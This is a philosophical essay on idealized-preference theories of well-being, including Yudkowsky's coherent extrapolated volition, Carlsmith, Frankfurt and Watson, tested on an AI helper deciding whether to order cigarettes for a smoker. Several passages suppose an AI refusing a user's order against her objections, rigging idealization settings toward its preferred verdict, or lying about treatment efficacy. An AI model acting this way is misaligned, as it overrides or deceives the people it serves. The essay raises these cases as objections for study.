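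The obvious repair, stipulating that the adviser is benevolent, makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means trying to promote her well-being, which the theory was meant to define. This is also a practical problem for a helper. Anyone who models a benevolent adviser for the smoker has to decide what benevolence towards her involves, and unless the answer comes from her, the result is partly benefactor-defined care.

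Shemmer proposes a different limit. The adviser must be able to justify its advice, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. Otherwise the advice "becomes an imposition". He imagines an informed self that goes through a religious conversion which its information permits but doesn't require. It may now want the actual person to convert too, but if she would be unreasonable to do so, it can't justifiably want that for her. Shemmer therefore argues that what the adviser can reasonably want for her depends on what it could reliably convey to her. He thinks this saves the theory from incoherence, but that the theory then no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. That mismatch might matter less to a helper than to a philosopher looking for a definition.

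Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, would give up the informed self. He compares its desires to a hypothetical contract. A contract binds people because they agreed to it, and one they would have signed under other conditions doesn't bind them in the same way. If desires matter because they are the person's own, a desire she would have under other conditions seems to lack authority for the same reason.

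Murphy also rejects the two usual reasons for bringing in better information. The first is that some desires rest on false beliefs. Murphy thinks the simple theory can deal with these on its own, and an approach that Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin suggests how, by counting only what people want for its own sake. Lonnie wants milk in order to feel better, so his wish to feel better already favours clear liquids. The second reason is that people don't want things they don't know about, such as the pineapple. Murphy's position is harder to accept here, since it seems odd that pineapple offers a man nothing until he wants it. But a helper can give him a piece, and if he likes it, the helper can rely on his present desire for more instead of consulting an imaginary version of him.

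### Enoch's question

A hypothetical contract can still be good evidence of whether its terms are fair. David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a similar possibility, that idealized preferences are only evidence of a good that exists independently of them. Enoch compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the reading on the watch *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and a weak battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, there is a reason to correct people's desires if they indicate what is good for them, but if the desires make things good, it is unclear what the correction is for.

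Enoch suspects that philosophers begin with actual desires, find that these give implausible answers, and improve the desires until the answers look right. A helper does the same if it keeps adding corrections until its modelled smoker quits. Enoch thinks plausible answers aren't enough to defend a theory, because many different theories could be built to give them. People usually try to find out more before deciding what to want, but he thinks this doesn't justify idealizing either, because they do it on the assumption, right or wrong, that there is an independent fact to discover. The one defence he allows is to say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealized desires as a replacement. Sobel notes that several of the best-known defenders of idealization were doing this.

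Sobel's own answer is that there is an independent fact about what the option would be like, though not about whether it is good. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has her clean her palate between samples, varies the order and makes sure she is equally hungry each time. The tester needn't have any view about which flavour should win. Similarly, if the woman wants to marry her sweetheart because she has a false picture of their life together, in a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would actually have. Sobel thinks informed desires have a special claim to count because accurate information connects them to their real objects. He also observes that anyone who wanted to rig the answers would hardly choose a fully informed self, since nobody can find out much about what it would want.

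In response to the idea that actual desires should count by default, Sobel doubts that people feel alienated from what they would want with better information. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might not be one's own.

Enoch was unconvinced. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he again pointed out that philosophers who explain value by people's responses usually privilege some of those responses over others. One could raise this against Sobel by asking why accuracy should give a desire more authority. Sobel admits that the woman, in an ordinary sense, wants to marry the man. If her desire counts for less because it rests on a mistake, avoiding mistakes seems to matter for some reason other than that she wants to avoid them.

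In a later reply, *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako draws an analogy with colour. He argues that even if colours depend on how things look to people, a thing may not be the colour it appears. A white shirt seen under a red lamp is still white, and people can say so without believing in a colour independent of all viewers. He also argues that in ordinary talk about reasons, people assume only that they can misrepresent things, not that an independent realm of value exists.

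The comparison shows that an account can correct people's responses and still depend on them, which is enough to answer the most general form of Enoch's challenge. It helps less in choosing the corrections, because people broadly agree about which light is good for looking at shirts but not about the right conditions for forming desires.

Sobel offers a way to choose which corrections to make, and it supports fewer than many ideal adviser theories include. If the point is to show the smoker what she is really choosing, she should understand smoking and quitting accurately. That gives no reason to make her more like the person she wishes to be, as extrapolated volition does, or to remove her craving from the model unless the craving distorts her understanding. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every life, so his defence works best for choices between a few options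 that a person can come to understand.

### Correcting facts

The objections are much stronger against the full ideal adviser than against modest factual correction. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about a person's options, and that she might accept a theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. In a later paper, which Sobel discusses, she appeals to what people would want under conditions that they themselves accept as authoritative when sober and aware. Murphy also allows that a more modest information requirement might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, although he thinks the simple theory needs no such requirement.

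Loeb's complaint is also less of a problem for modest correction. It would be strange if what is good for a person depended on the science of her day, but a helper can only use the science available at the time. The helper is trying to act well on what it knows, which it can do without defining the good.

Zhuang's objection to Railton supports the same conclusion. In the example, David is miserable in a foreign country and turns on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that an informed David would want him to go. If nobody can tell, the theory rests on personal desires that it hasn't explained. If the answer comes from David's present love of music, his good depends on his current state of mind, and Railton wanted something more independent. If it comes from a love of music that only the informed David would have, the actual David has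 no reason to care. These are problems for Railton's attempt to explain value by independent facts, but a helper that wants to use David's own standard can rely on his present love of music and tell him about the festival.

Velleman's objection still applies, because the helper has to choose how to tell Fred the facts. Often the wording hardly matters. Almost any way of telling Fred that the diamond is in box B will send him there. The wording matters more when the facts are about what an experience would be like, and those are the facts that Sidgwick and Sobel most wanted people to have.

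The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is therefore a much harder case than Fred. A helper may be convinced that the marriage will fail, and a friend who had watched the couple for years might agree. This is a factual claim, so making it doesn't replace her values with the helper's. But she can't open a box to check it, and she may know things about the man that the helper doesn't. If she believes the forecast and still wants to marry him, correcting the facts gives the helper no reason to stand in her way. If she doesn't believe it, each can claim that the other would change their mind if they knew more.

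## Who chooses the idealization

A helper who tells the woman that her marriage will probably fail is only correcting a belief. Most proposals for idealizing people also change how they think and what they care about, and someone has to decide how far those changes go. Yudkowsky's proposal changes people more than most other proposals do, and he was unusually frank about what its designers would have to choose.

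### Coherent extrapolated volition

When Yudkowsky applied extrapolated volition to all of humanity, he called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A superintelligent AI would model living people's minds and run an idealization procedure on the models. Ideally, it would estimate what each person would think if someone gave them new knowledge, had them reflect for a year and then watched them grow up for another fifty. The procedure has roughly these parts:

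1. The AI gives the modelled person knowledge they lack, such as which box holds Fred's diamond.
2. It gives them more time and ability to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week, see a simpler way and prefer it.
3. It makes them more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that he is doing it because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
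4. It lets the modelled people influence one another as they develop, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.
5. It looks for wishes that the modelled people share, and acts on those. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people can outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.
6. It lets the shared wishes rewrite the procedure. If people turn out not to want an AI that runs on their extrapolated wishes, it replaces itself with something they do want, or shuts down.

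Yudkowsky expected many extrapolations to be uncertain, for two reasons. *Spread* means that the AI can't predict the outcome, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. If humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

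Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to stop things more readily than it starts them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. That wouldn't justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, though it might justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. He partly withdrew this rule in the same essay because he worried that building it in from the start could make a bad procedure too hard to replace.

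The design keeps the programmers' moral opinions out of the AI as far as it can. But Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers would still choose where the process starts, and that different starting points might lead to different results. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. Arbital's later account concedes that even terms like "know more" seem value-laden. It proposes giving equal weight to everyone now alive. A commenter there objects that one could as easily weight people by their current influence, or include everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of these options is the obvious one to agree on.

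### Six settings and one smoker

Idealizing a single person avoids the problem of whom to include, but a helper still has to make at least six choices before it can start. The table shows two ways of making them for the smoker who asked for a pack. She knows the main risks and enjoys smoking, but wishes she didn't want to. In the "briefing", the helper changes its model of her as little as possible. In the "trial life", it lets the modelled smoker find out what giving up is like.

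| What the helper must settle | Briefing | Trial life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts to add | Her own risks and her chances with treatment, as figures | The same figures, plus how illness and life without cigarettes feel |
| In what order | As she asks for them | Life without cigarettes first, so that she can judge without a craving |
| Which errors to correct | False beliefs and bad arithmetic | Weak self-control as well |
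| How much she may change | Her character and cravings stay as they are | She may lose the craving and get used to a new life |
| When to stop | When no further fact would change her answer | After five modelled years |
| What to do if repeated runs disagree | Do what she asked | Follow most of the runs |
| Likely verdict | Order the pack | Decline the order |

Both helpers use only true information, and neither needs an opinion about whether people should smoke. The first can point out that the smoker it models is still recognizably her. The second can answer, following Sidgwick, that her forecast of quitting is incomplete until she knows how it feels, and that it strengthened her self-control only because she wishes she had more.

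The trial life can fairly be called biased toward quitting, because many people who go five years without cigarettes stop missing them. But five modelled years of smoking without illness would be biased toward smoking, and the briefing holds the smoker's craving fixed. The choice of settings matters less for a smoker who has tried to quit twice this year and has told the helper to refuse her orders, because most settings would give the same answer.

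The argument that idealizing someone puts the helper's judgment in place of theirs then goes like this:

1. What the idealized person wants depends on the settings.
2. Neither the facts nor the actual person's attitudes determine all of the settings.
3. The helper can't run the procedure until someone has determined them.
4. So whoever runs the procedure supplies part of the answer.

The second step is the most open to dispute, because the right settings might be those that best detect what is really good for her. But then, as in Enoch's challenge, her idealized preferences are only evidence of a good that exists independently of them, and the helper is no longer using her standard.

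The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. If the smoker has no view about whether five modelled years are enough, a helper that picks five hasn't overruled her. The problem arises when it uses the result to overrule her on whether she gets her cigarettes, because she does have a view about that.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for the second step in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). His best guess had long been that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He still finds the idea useful but no longer thinks it can provide an authoritative standard.

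He starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a known place in its program. Engineers could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the goal stayed the same. In humans, wants, beliefs and habits are tangled together with no separate place for goals, and idealization is meant to extract a clear set of values from them. So a helper can't promise to leave a person's values unchanged while improving everything else, because on this theory the improved person's attitudes determine what those values are. The theory also needs some way to distinguish idealization from other changes that can give someone new values, such as a blow to the head.

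Equally good procedures for idealizing preferences can give different answers, a problem called *indeterminacy*. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, which compute something a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. It can't explain to him what this is. The actual Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has become an alien.

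A more ordinary example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealization includes reading the book, he ideally values himself above others, and if it doesn't, he may not. More information won't settle this, since he already knows what the book would do to him. He needs to know whether to count the change as insight or brainwashing.

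Similar things happen by accident in real life. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, moves to Delaware with her, and picks up her taste for the Stoics and her libertarian friends. If he had met someone else first, he might have ended up with quite different values. These cases show that people could diverge, and experiments on reflection can suggest how often they do.

Using whichever procedure the idealized person would choose is *circular*, because the helper must already know how to idealize the person who does the choosing. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Requiring a procedure to produce someone who approves of it doesn't help much, because competent brainwashers could make their victims grateful. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years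 and verify one another's reasoning, a hundred copies could presumably do better.

The last problem, *passivity*, is that people who follow the theory always have to look elsewhere for an answer. Suppose a woman with full information asks what she should do. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. She already has it, so she still has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a person's values instead of discovering them. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend was free to reject that self.

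Passivity may be the most serious of the three for a helper. If the smoker hasn't yet decided what kind of person to be, the helper can't find her decision by modelling her more carefully. It could still predict what she would decide, but she might decide one thing after a good night's sleep and another after a quarrel. The helper would then have another setting to choose, namely the circumstances in which she decides.

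### Asking the person how to idealize them

One reply is to let the smoker choose how her preferences are idealized. Many people have preferences about how others should consult them. She might want the helper to ask her on Sunday morning, give her the figures and leave out the photographs. Those preferences settle the timing and the presentation, and a helper that claims to defer to her has no excuse for ignoring them.

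Yudkowsky built the same idea into CEV. The AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out what he would want under extrapolation. Yudkowsky also proposed a way to avoid circularity. People can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, then use that definition to guide the next round of improvement, and so on. Asking what definition they would choose if they were wiser doesn't help, because that question already assumes a definition.

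This removes the circularity because each round relies only on the one before, but the first round still relies on what the programmers chose. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he didn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere good. That is sensible for someone who thinks the likely alternative is extinction, but less reassuring for the smoker, who could end up with or without cigarettes depending on the starting procedure.

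Carlsmith raises further difficulties. People disagree with themselves about how to reflect, just as they do about what to want. It also isn't obvious why preferences about how to reflect should outrank other preferences. The smoker's wish that the helper listen to her Sunday self is one of her wants, like her wish for a cigarette. And if the helper treats her meta-preferences as final, she can't be mistaken about them. Someone might prefer a procedure that fixes their current beliefs early and never exposes them to a contrary fact. A helper that obeys will produce an "idealized" preference based on ignorance, while one that refuses is applying its own idea of good reflection.

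People's meta-preferences still settle much of how their preferences should be idealized. For a decision about cigarettes they may settle enough, because people know roughly when they think clearly and whom they trust. But hardly anyone has a view about how a machine should weigh decades of their modelled life, so appealing to meta-preferences works less well as the idealization gets more ambitious.

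### Small steps

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests that people can avoid choosing a complete procedure in advance by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". A person first makes an improvement she clearly trusts, such as getting out of immediate danger. The slightly improved person, who is probably better at choosing than the original was, then chooses the next improvement, so nobody has to specify the endpoint. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable process to defer to.

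The man with his one film also approved every step, but his steps made him more comfortable, whereas these should make someone a better judge. A helper still has to know which steps do that. The commenter acknowledges that the method quickly loses its value once people have fixed whatever is most obviously wrong, and they then face hard choices about which idealizations are best. Even the simple early steps involve values, because a person has conflicting desires and different steps can strengthen different ones.

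For the smoker, this can happen at the first step. The helper might wait for her craving to pass before asking her anything, or it might let her have one cigarette so that she can concentrate. Both are sensible ways to help someone think, and she may well be glad afterward of whichever one the helper picks. But waiting gives more weight to her wish to quit, and the cigarette gives more weight to her enjoyment of smoking.

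If a real person takes small steps, she can stop when she no longer likes where they lead. This is one practical advantage over a single large extrapolation, but she loses it if a helper runs all of the steps inside a model.

### Acting only where the answers agree

A helper could also try many reasonable procedures and act only on what they all recommend. In Arbital's example, an AI finds that people firmly want not to be killed by a paperclip-making machine but disagree about pizza toppings. It should protect them from the machine and not interfere with their pizzas. Carlsmith similarly thinks none of his remotely plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks or torturing cats. Doing so would therefore be a mistake for him, even if there is no single correct way to idealize him.

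This reply is stronger than the others, since a standard can be vague and still rule things out. But someone has to decide which procedures are reasonable. If the helper includes brainwashing, the procedures will agree on almost nothing, and if it includes only procedures it likes, they will agree too easily.

Yudkowsky saw this danger in his own proposal. If the first definition of what humanity "wants" gave no coherent answer, he would let the AI vary how far it extrapolated and try one other order of evaluation, but not search through every possible definition. If the whole approach failed, he thought the programmers should get perhaps three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes would give them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). By the same measure, a helper with two options for each of the six settings in the table can choose among 64 procedures,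 which gives it six bits. When the question is whether to order cigarettes, the helper needs only one procedure that gives the answer it prefers. Soares's suspicion that helpers steer how the weak develop is a good reason to take this danger seriously.

The helper could commit to its list of procedures before seeing any results. This would keep it from picking a convenient answer, but also from noticing that something had gone wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV machine. They may cancel it if they look at the result first and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle, but a fault in the machine could destroy them if they don't look. One proposed compromise is to let a single person see the result and say only whether to go ahead. Yudkowsky called this person the Last Judge, and worried that a judge from the America of 1800 might have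 rejected the America of 2000.

The problem is smaller with one smoker, because she can judge for herself. The helper tells her what it proposes and she can refuse. She may refuse something that a wiser version of her would have welcomed, but she loses much less by refusing than humanity might.

Agreement doesn't settle her case, however, because the briefing supports ordering the pack and the trial life supports declining. Both support some of the same conclusions, such as that nobody should sell her contaminated cigarettes and that she should remain able to quit later. But the helper still needs a default for the order itself, and doing nothing isn't neutral, because then she gets no cigarettes. The most deferential default is to do what she asks or invite her to think it over, so where idealizations conflict, the helper falls back on her present wants or her reflective preferences.

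This leaves the gap for her to fill, which fits Yudkowsky's advice to wait for decisions that people haven't made. It also fits how Carlsmith views his own idealized selves. He likes to imagine a "ghost" version of himself that can travel anywhere, explore any possible life and report back. He would trust its early reports a lot and its later, stranger ones less, but he would treat them all as advice and decide for himself. A helper could likewise tell the smoker that in most of its models of her she was glad to have quit, and explain what it assumed.

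Not everyone can fill the gap, as Soares's baby had no view about growing up. Yudkowsky doubted that extrapolating an infant's volition on its own would lead to an ordinary adult, which was one reason he wanted to start from humanity's shared volition instead of each individual's. He also thought that control could later pass from a collective procedure to individuals, but could never pass back if the procedure started with individuals. He knew that a collective procedure let a majority affect people without their consent, and he wasn't sure it was right.

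### Two proposals from 2026

Recent work tends to limit extrapolation or do without it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, share Yudkowsky's view that AI should serve something better than people's existing preferences. But they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so that nothing is off limits if idealized people would want it. They propose a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. People's differing values apply only above that floor.

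The floor matters when a lie would help. People who overestimate a treatment are more likely to stick to it, so an AI that optimizes only for outcomes would learn to exaggerate. It might tell the smoker that nicotine patches work better than they do. Her idealized self, pleased to have quit, might approve. A CEV agent that predicted this approval would deceive her, while an AI with the floor could choose what to emphasize but not say anything false.

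Kazeev and Phan defend the floor by arguing that an evaluator can check accuracy against reality, or honesty against what the AI represents as true, without asking what anyone prefers. They admit that choosing such standards is itself part of a tradition. They also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, which is a claim about reflective preferences that someone could test by asking people. For anyone who would rather have the comforting lie, the honesty rule is care on the designers' terms. The rule still protects deference in most other cases, because people can't correct a helper's mistakes if it has misled them. The floor doesn't tell the helper whether to order the cigarettes, since Kazeev and Phan leave the choice of goal to the user.

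Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, move further away from CEV. The group, which includes researchers at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They count CEV as a forerunner but don't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. They care more about who decides. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to bring their actions into line with their higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. A user could also choose a system that just follows instructions.

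This avoids much of the argument against idealization, because the smoker decides whether she wants an assistant that pushes back. Part of the argument still applies if she signs up for an assistant that supports her long-term development, because she has authorized it to look for her better self without saying how. The assistant still has to interpret "development", and it could interpret it as the trial life.

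### Deference as a matter of degree

Even if a helper always fills some of the gaps, not all idealizing care is benefactor-defined. In an example from Arbital, someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, so no consistent ranking fits her preferences. A helper could offer her all three at once, work out which she would enjoy most, predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular, or just let her choose. These methods may lead to different pizzas, and nothing about her makes one of them correct. But she likes all three toppings better than green peppers, so a helper that serves her green peppers because it likes them has clearly stopped deferring to her. So has one that gives her pepperoni for the taste when she is a vegetarian.

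The gaps in her preferences therefore give the helper some freedom, but only within limits that she sets. How deferential the helper is depends on how much of the procedure came from her, whether the helper settled the rest before it knew the answer, and what it does with the result. Two helpers can have the same theory of her ideal preferences and differ in whether they leave the decision with her. One runs the trial life and refuses to order the pack, however much she objects. The other runs the same trial life, tells her what it found, and orders the pack if she still wants it.

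Some decisions may be the smoker's to make, whatever she would ideally want. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines law-abiding neighbours who spend their money on paperclips and keep stacks of them in the garage. Other people may think this a waste, but a liberal society treats it as the neighbours' own business. He calls wishes about what others do within their own sphere "meddling preferences". On this view, a helper can know that smoking in her own home is up to her without knowing what she would ideally want. But the boundary comes from shared norms, and Carlsmith accepts that people dispute where it lies. For example, the boundary is fairly clear if she lives alone but much less clear if a child is in the room.

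## Desires about desires as a middle standard

The smoker would rather not have her craving. Some philosophers think attitudes like this determine what a person really wants. On their view, helping people on their own terms means serving the desires they endorse having. This standard lies between present wants and idealized preferences. A standard based on present wants gave the helper no way to weigh her craving against her wish to be rid of it, while this one favours the wish. It also doesn't require an improved version of her, because she actually has the wish.

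### Three addicts

The best-known version comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Course notes from Pomona College give its definitions:

- A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke.
- A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
- A *second-order volition* is a particular kind of second-order desire, namely that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

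A doctor who is curious about what his addicted patients feel might want to have their craving without wanting it to make him take the drug. He would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt thought having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire, and when he does, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton may have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. Frankfurt denied that this man's will is free, since he would crave the drug whatever he thought of it, but still held him responsible for taking it.

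Frankfurt meant his account to explain free will, so using it to guide a helper extends it beyond that purpose. This use is appealing because the helper can side with an unwilling smoker against her craving, and order cigarettes for a willing one, without deciding whether smoking is bad or modelling five years of anyone's life. The helper can also ask a smoker which kind she is, and she can correct it if it guesses wrong.

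In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argued that a desire the person rejects gives them no reason to act on it. He imagined a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. He thought it would be absurd to say that this urge gives him a weak reason to kill him, which his better reasons outweigh. This seems too strict for the smoker, because her craving hurts. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) points out that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering and so give a person a reason to get rid of the desire, by satisfying it or in some other way. A helper that sides with her wish to quit therefore still has a reason to offer her a nicotine patch.

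### What her wish asks for

Two people can both say they wish they weren't smokers and mean different things. The philosopher Greenspan, applying Frankfurt's account to her own years as a smoker, recalls that she minded smoking for its ill effects and didn't object to the desire itself. She would have been content to keep the craving if she could have dropped the habit just as easily. Another smoker might hate the craving most, and would need different help.

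A smoker may want to resist her craving without wanting someone else to stop her from smoking. She may want to turn down the cigarette herself, and a helper that refuses her order makes her abstain without giving her that. So the fact that she endorses quitting doesn't show that the helper should refuse. That also depends on what she wants others to be allowed to do to her, which the helper has to ask about. Surveys and field experiments show how often people want such help.

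### Why the higher desire should win

Watson's main objection is that second-order volitions are themselves just desires. Adding one to a conflict, he argues, adds another competing desire without giving the person a reason to favour it. She could be a wanton about her second-order desires, having several and not caring which wins.

Watson proposes looking at what people *value* instead. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing anything good in doing so. Her values come from her judgment of what is worthwhile, while hunger, anger and cravings can arise and persist whatever she judges. Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order of deliberation wrong. People usually ask which course of action is worth taking, and only then want the matching desire to prevail. The smoker probably started by wanting to be able to climb stairs at seventy, rather than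 by reviewing her desires, and her wish to lose the craving followed from that.

This gives the wish some authority that its rank alone couldn't. It also keeps a helper from treating every appetite as foreign to the person who has it. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and that these may be among the best parts of a life. Someone who had never craved tobacco could hardly understand the pleasure of smoking after a good meal. A smoker who would feel the loss of that pleasure values it, so a helper would be wrong to dismiss it as only a craving.

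But Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends she would state "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", so someone again has to decide which moments those are. Watson observes that a desire can temporarily colour a person's judgment, so that she sincerely calls something worthwhile only while she wants it. The smoker at eleven at night may be in this state, or she may be more honest then about what she enjoys than she is on Sunday morning, when she is thinking about what her doctor would say.

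### Where the endorsements stop

If a desire needs a higher desire to make it the person's own, the higher desire seems to need one too, and so on without end. Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question remains. Watson called this arbitrary. The philosopher Piper adds that nobody can simply decide whether a question remains, and that being too tired to go on asking gives a desire no authority. Peeters writes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

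His later answer was *wholeheartedness*. A person is wholehearted about a motive if it doesn't conflict with what she wants at any higher level. Scanlon's *Reasons and Passions* describes this as a shift of emphasis, from whether a person's first-order and higher-order desires match to which higher-order attitudes she stands behind. Since wholeheartedness requires only an absence of conflict, nobody has to form an endless series of endorsements. Peeters accepts that this stops the regress, but doubts that it explains what makes someone a person.

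Wholeheartedness is less useful to a helper, because the people who most need help with their desires are usually in conflict. If the smoker is torn about whether she wants to be a smoker, wholeheartedness describes her state after she makes up her mind, so the helper can't use it to decide which side to take before then. She could also become wholehearted by giving up. Frankfurt counts "weary resignation" as a form of acceptance, so a smoker who has failed to quit ten times and stopped minding would qualify. Similarly, Greenspan writes that after several failed attempts to write without cigarettes, she might have decided that she needed to smoke while working. That would have ended the conflict, but perhaps only because she had talked herself out of noticing the harm. She thinks it would have been better to postpone quitting and keep the aim.

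Michael Bratman uses plans to explain why some attitudes have authority. People make plans that organize their lives over months and years, and they adopt policies about what to count as a reason. The smoker might have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides what to buy. Such a policy can represent her own standpoint because it connects what she does this week with what she does next year, and no higher desire has to approve it. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argues that the norms of planning, such as consistency and stability over time, track the conditions under which a planning agent governs herself. Millgram compares this with other attempts to find a mental state that the person hasn't disowned, and calls Bratman's choice of policies thoughtful and plausible.

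Policies would be useful to a helper because they are fairly concrete and people often announce them. But Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, raises the case of an "unwilling but planning addict", whose intentions are stable although his actions aren't straightforwardly his own. The smoker, for example, might buy a carton every Friday so that she never runs out, and hate doing it. Bratman could reply that she plans her purchases but has no policy of treating the craving as a good reason. That seems right, but a helper that sees only her purchases can't tell whether she has such a policy.

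### Shame that someone taught

Watson also describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Unlike a celibate who forgoes sex while admitting it has some value, this man sees no value in it at all. His case has the same structure as the unwilling smoker's, since he has a desire he firmly wishes to be without. Suppose his desires are harmless and his shame comes from a frightening childhood. A helper that sides with the higher desire will help him suppress his sexual desires, and this will appall many people who were glad to see it side with the smoker's higher desire.

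This suggests that the smoker's case is persuasive partly because readers already think smoking is bad. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog makes this point about heroin. People tend to see a desire for something they disapprove of as foreign to a person's true self, so an addict who wants to quit is a poor test of whether second-order desires matter. The ashamed man is a better test because his second-order desire opposes something most readers consider harmless. Readers who side with his first-order desire were probably judging both cases by their own values. A helper could easily make the same mistake while believing that it was deferring to the person.

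Irving Thalberg asks whether people act less freely when they act on an attitude that comes from childhood conditioning, brainwashing or hypnosis. Frankfurt answers that the attitude's history doesn't matter. He says people become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them now, whatever produced them, and that even blind causes outside someone's control could leave her with exactly the will she wants. This view has much in its favor, because everyone's attitudes have causes. The smoker may wish to quit because of an advertisement she saw at school, and a helper who discounted every endorsement that other people had instilled would have few left to consider.

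Frankfurt's answer works much less well when the helper itself shaped the person's desires. Alice's assistant soothed her until she was content to eat badly, and on his account there may be nothing wrong with her will. So a helper that relies on endorsement needs at least one rule about where endorsements come from, which is to ignore those it produced itself. It can adopt this rule without a theory of good upbringing, although it may find its own influence hard to trace.

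The rule doesn't help the ashamed man. Watson's account helps some people like him, because it separates values from what Watson calls acculturated attitudes. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still feel guilty about leaving a marriage that she sees no reason to continue, and a helper can side with her judgment against the guilt. But the ashamed man still believes what he was taught. The helper can tell him that such desires are common and don't harm anyone. If he is still ashamed after listening, a helper that overrides him is relying on its own view of sex, however sensible that view is. Preferences that people form under deprivation raise a related problem.

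### People with no opinion about their desires

A helper that could act only on desires people had explicitly endorsed would do almost nothing. Most people have never asked themselves whether they want to want pineapple on a pizza, and Greenspan notes that someone can reflect on the rest of her life and still be a wanton about smoking.

Frankfurt treats acceptance as the normal condition. On his view, people mostly go along with what they feel and want without noticing, and a desire is foreign to them only if they resist it. A helper can therefore fill ordinary requests as they come and look more closely when it sees signs that a person is resisting their own desire. In most cases it behaves just like a helper that serves present wants.

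Frankfurt also has a way to tell which unexamined desires matter. Someone may idly want to flick away a crumb, and be quite willing to do it, but she wouldn't mind if the desire vanished first. When people *care* about something, they want to go on wanting it, and they feel it as a lapse if the desire starts to fade. A helper can therefore ask whether someone would mind losing a desire. The smoker would be glad to lose her craving but horrified to lose her interest in her children.

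The question helps with the man who approved every step towards watching one film a day. In year one he presumably cared about his friends or his work, and so wanted to go on caring about them. If the helper could foresee that the changes would weaken those concerns, the changes went against something he wanted at the time. We can make this objection on his own terms, without appealing to an extrapolated version of him. It fails only if he already didn't mind whether he kept those concerns.

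### Strong evaluation

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought Frankfurt's idea was incomplete. In *What Is Human Agency?*, he distinguished between weighing desires by how much one wants their objects and judging the worth of the desires themselves, which he called *strong evaluation*. A smoker who decides that a cigarette isn't worth tonight's headache is only weighing. If she thinks it is undignified to let a craving control her day, she is evaluating strongly, and she would think so even if cigarettes were free and harmless. Taylor also held that putting such a judgment into words partly shapes it, although the wording can still be mistaken.

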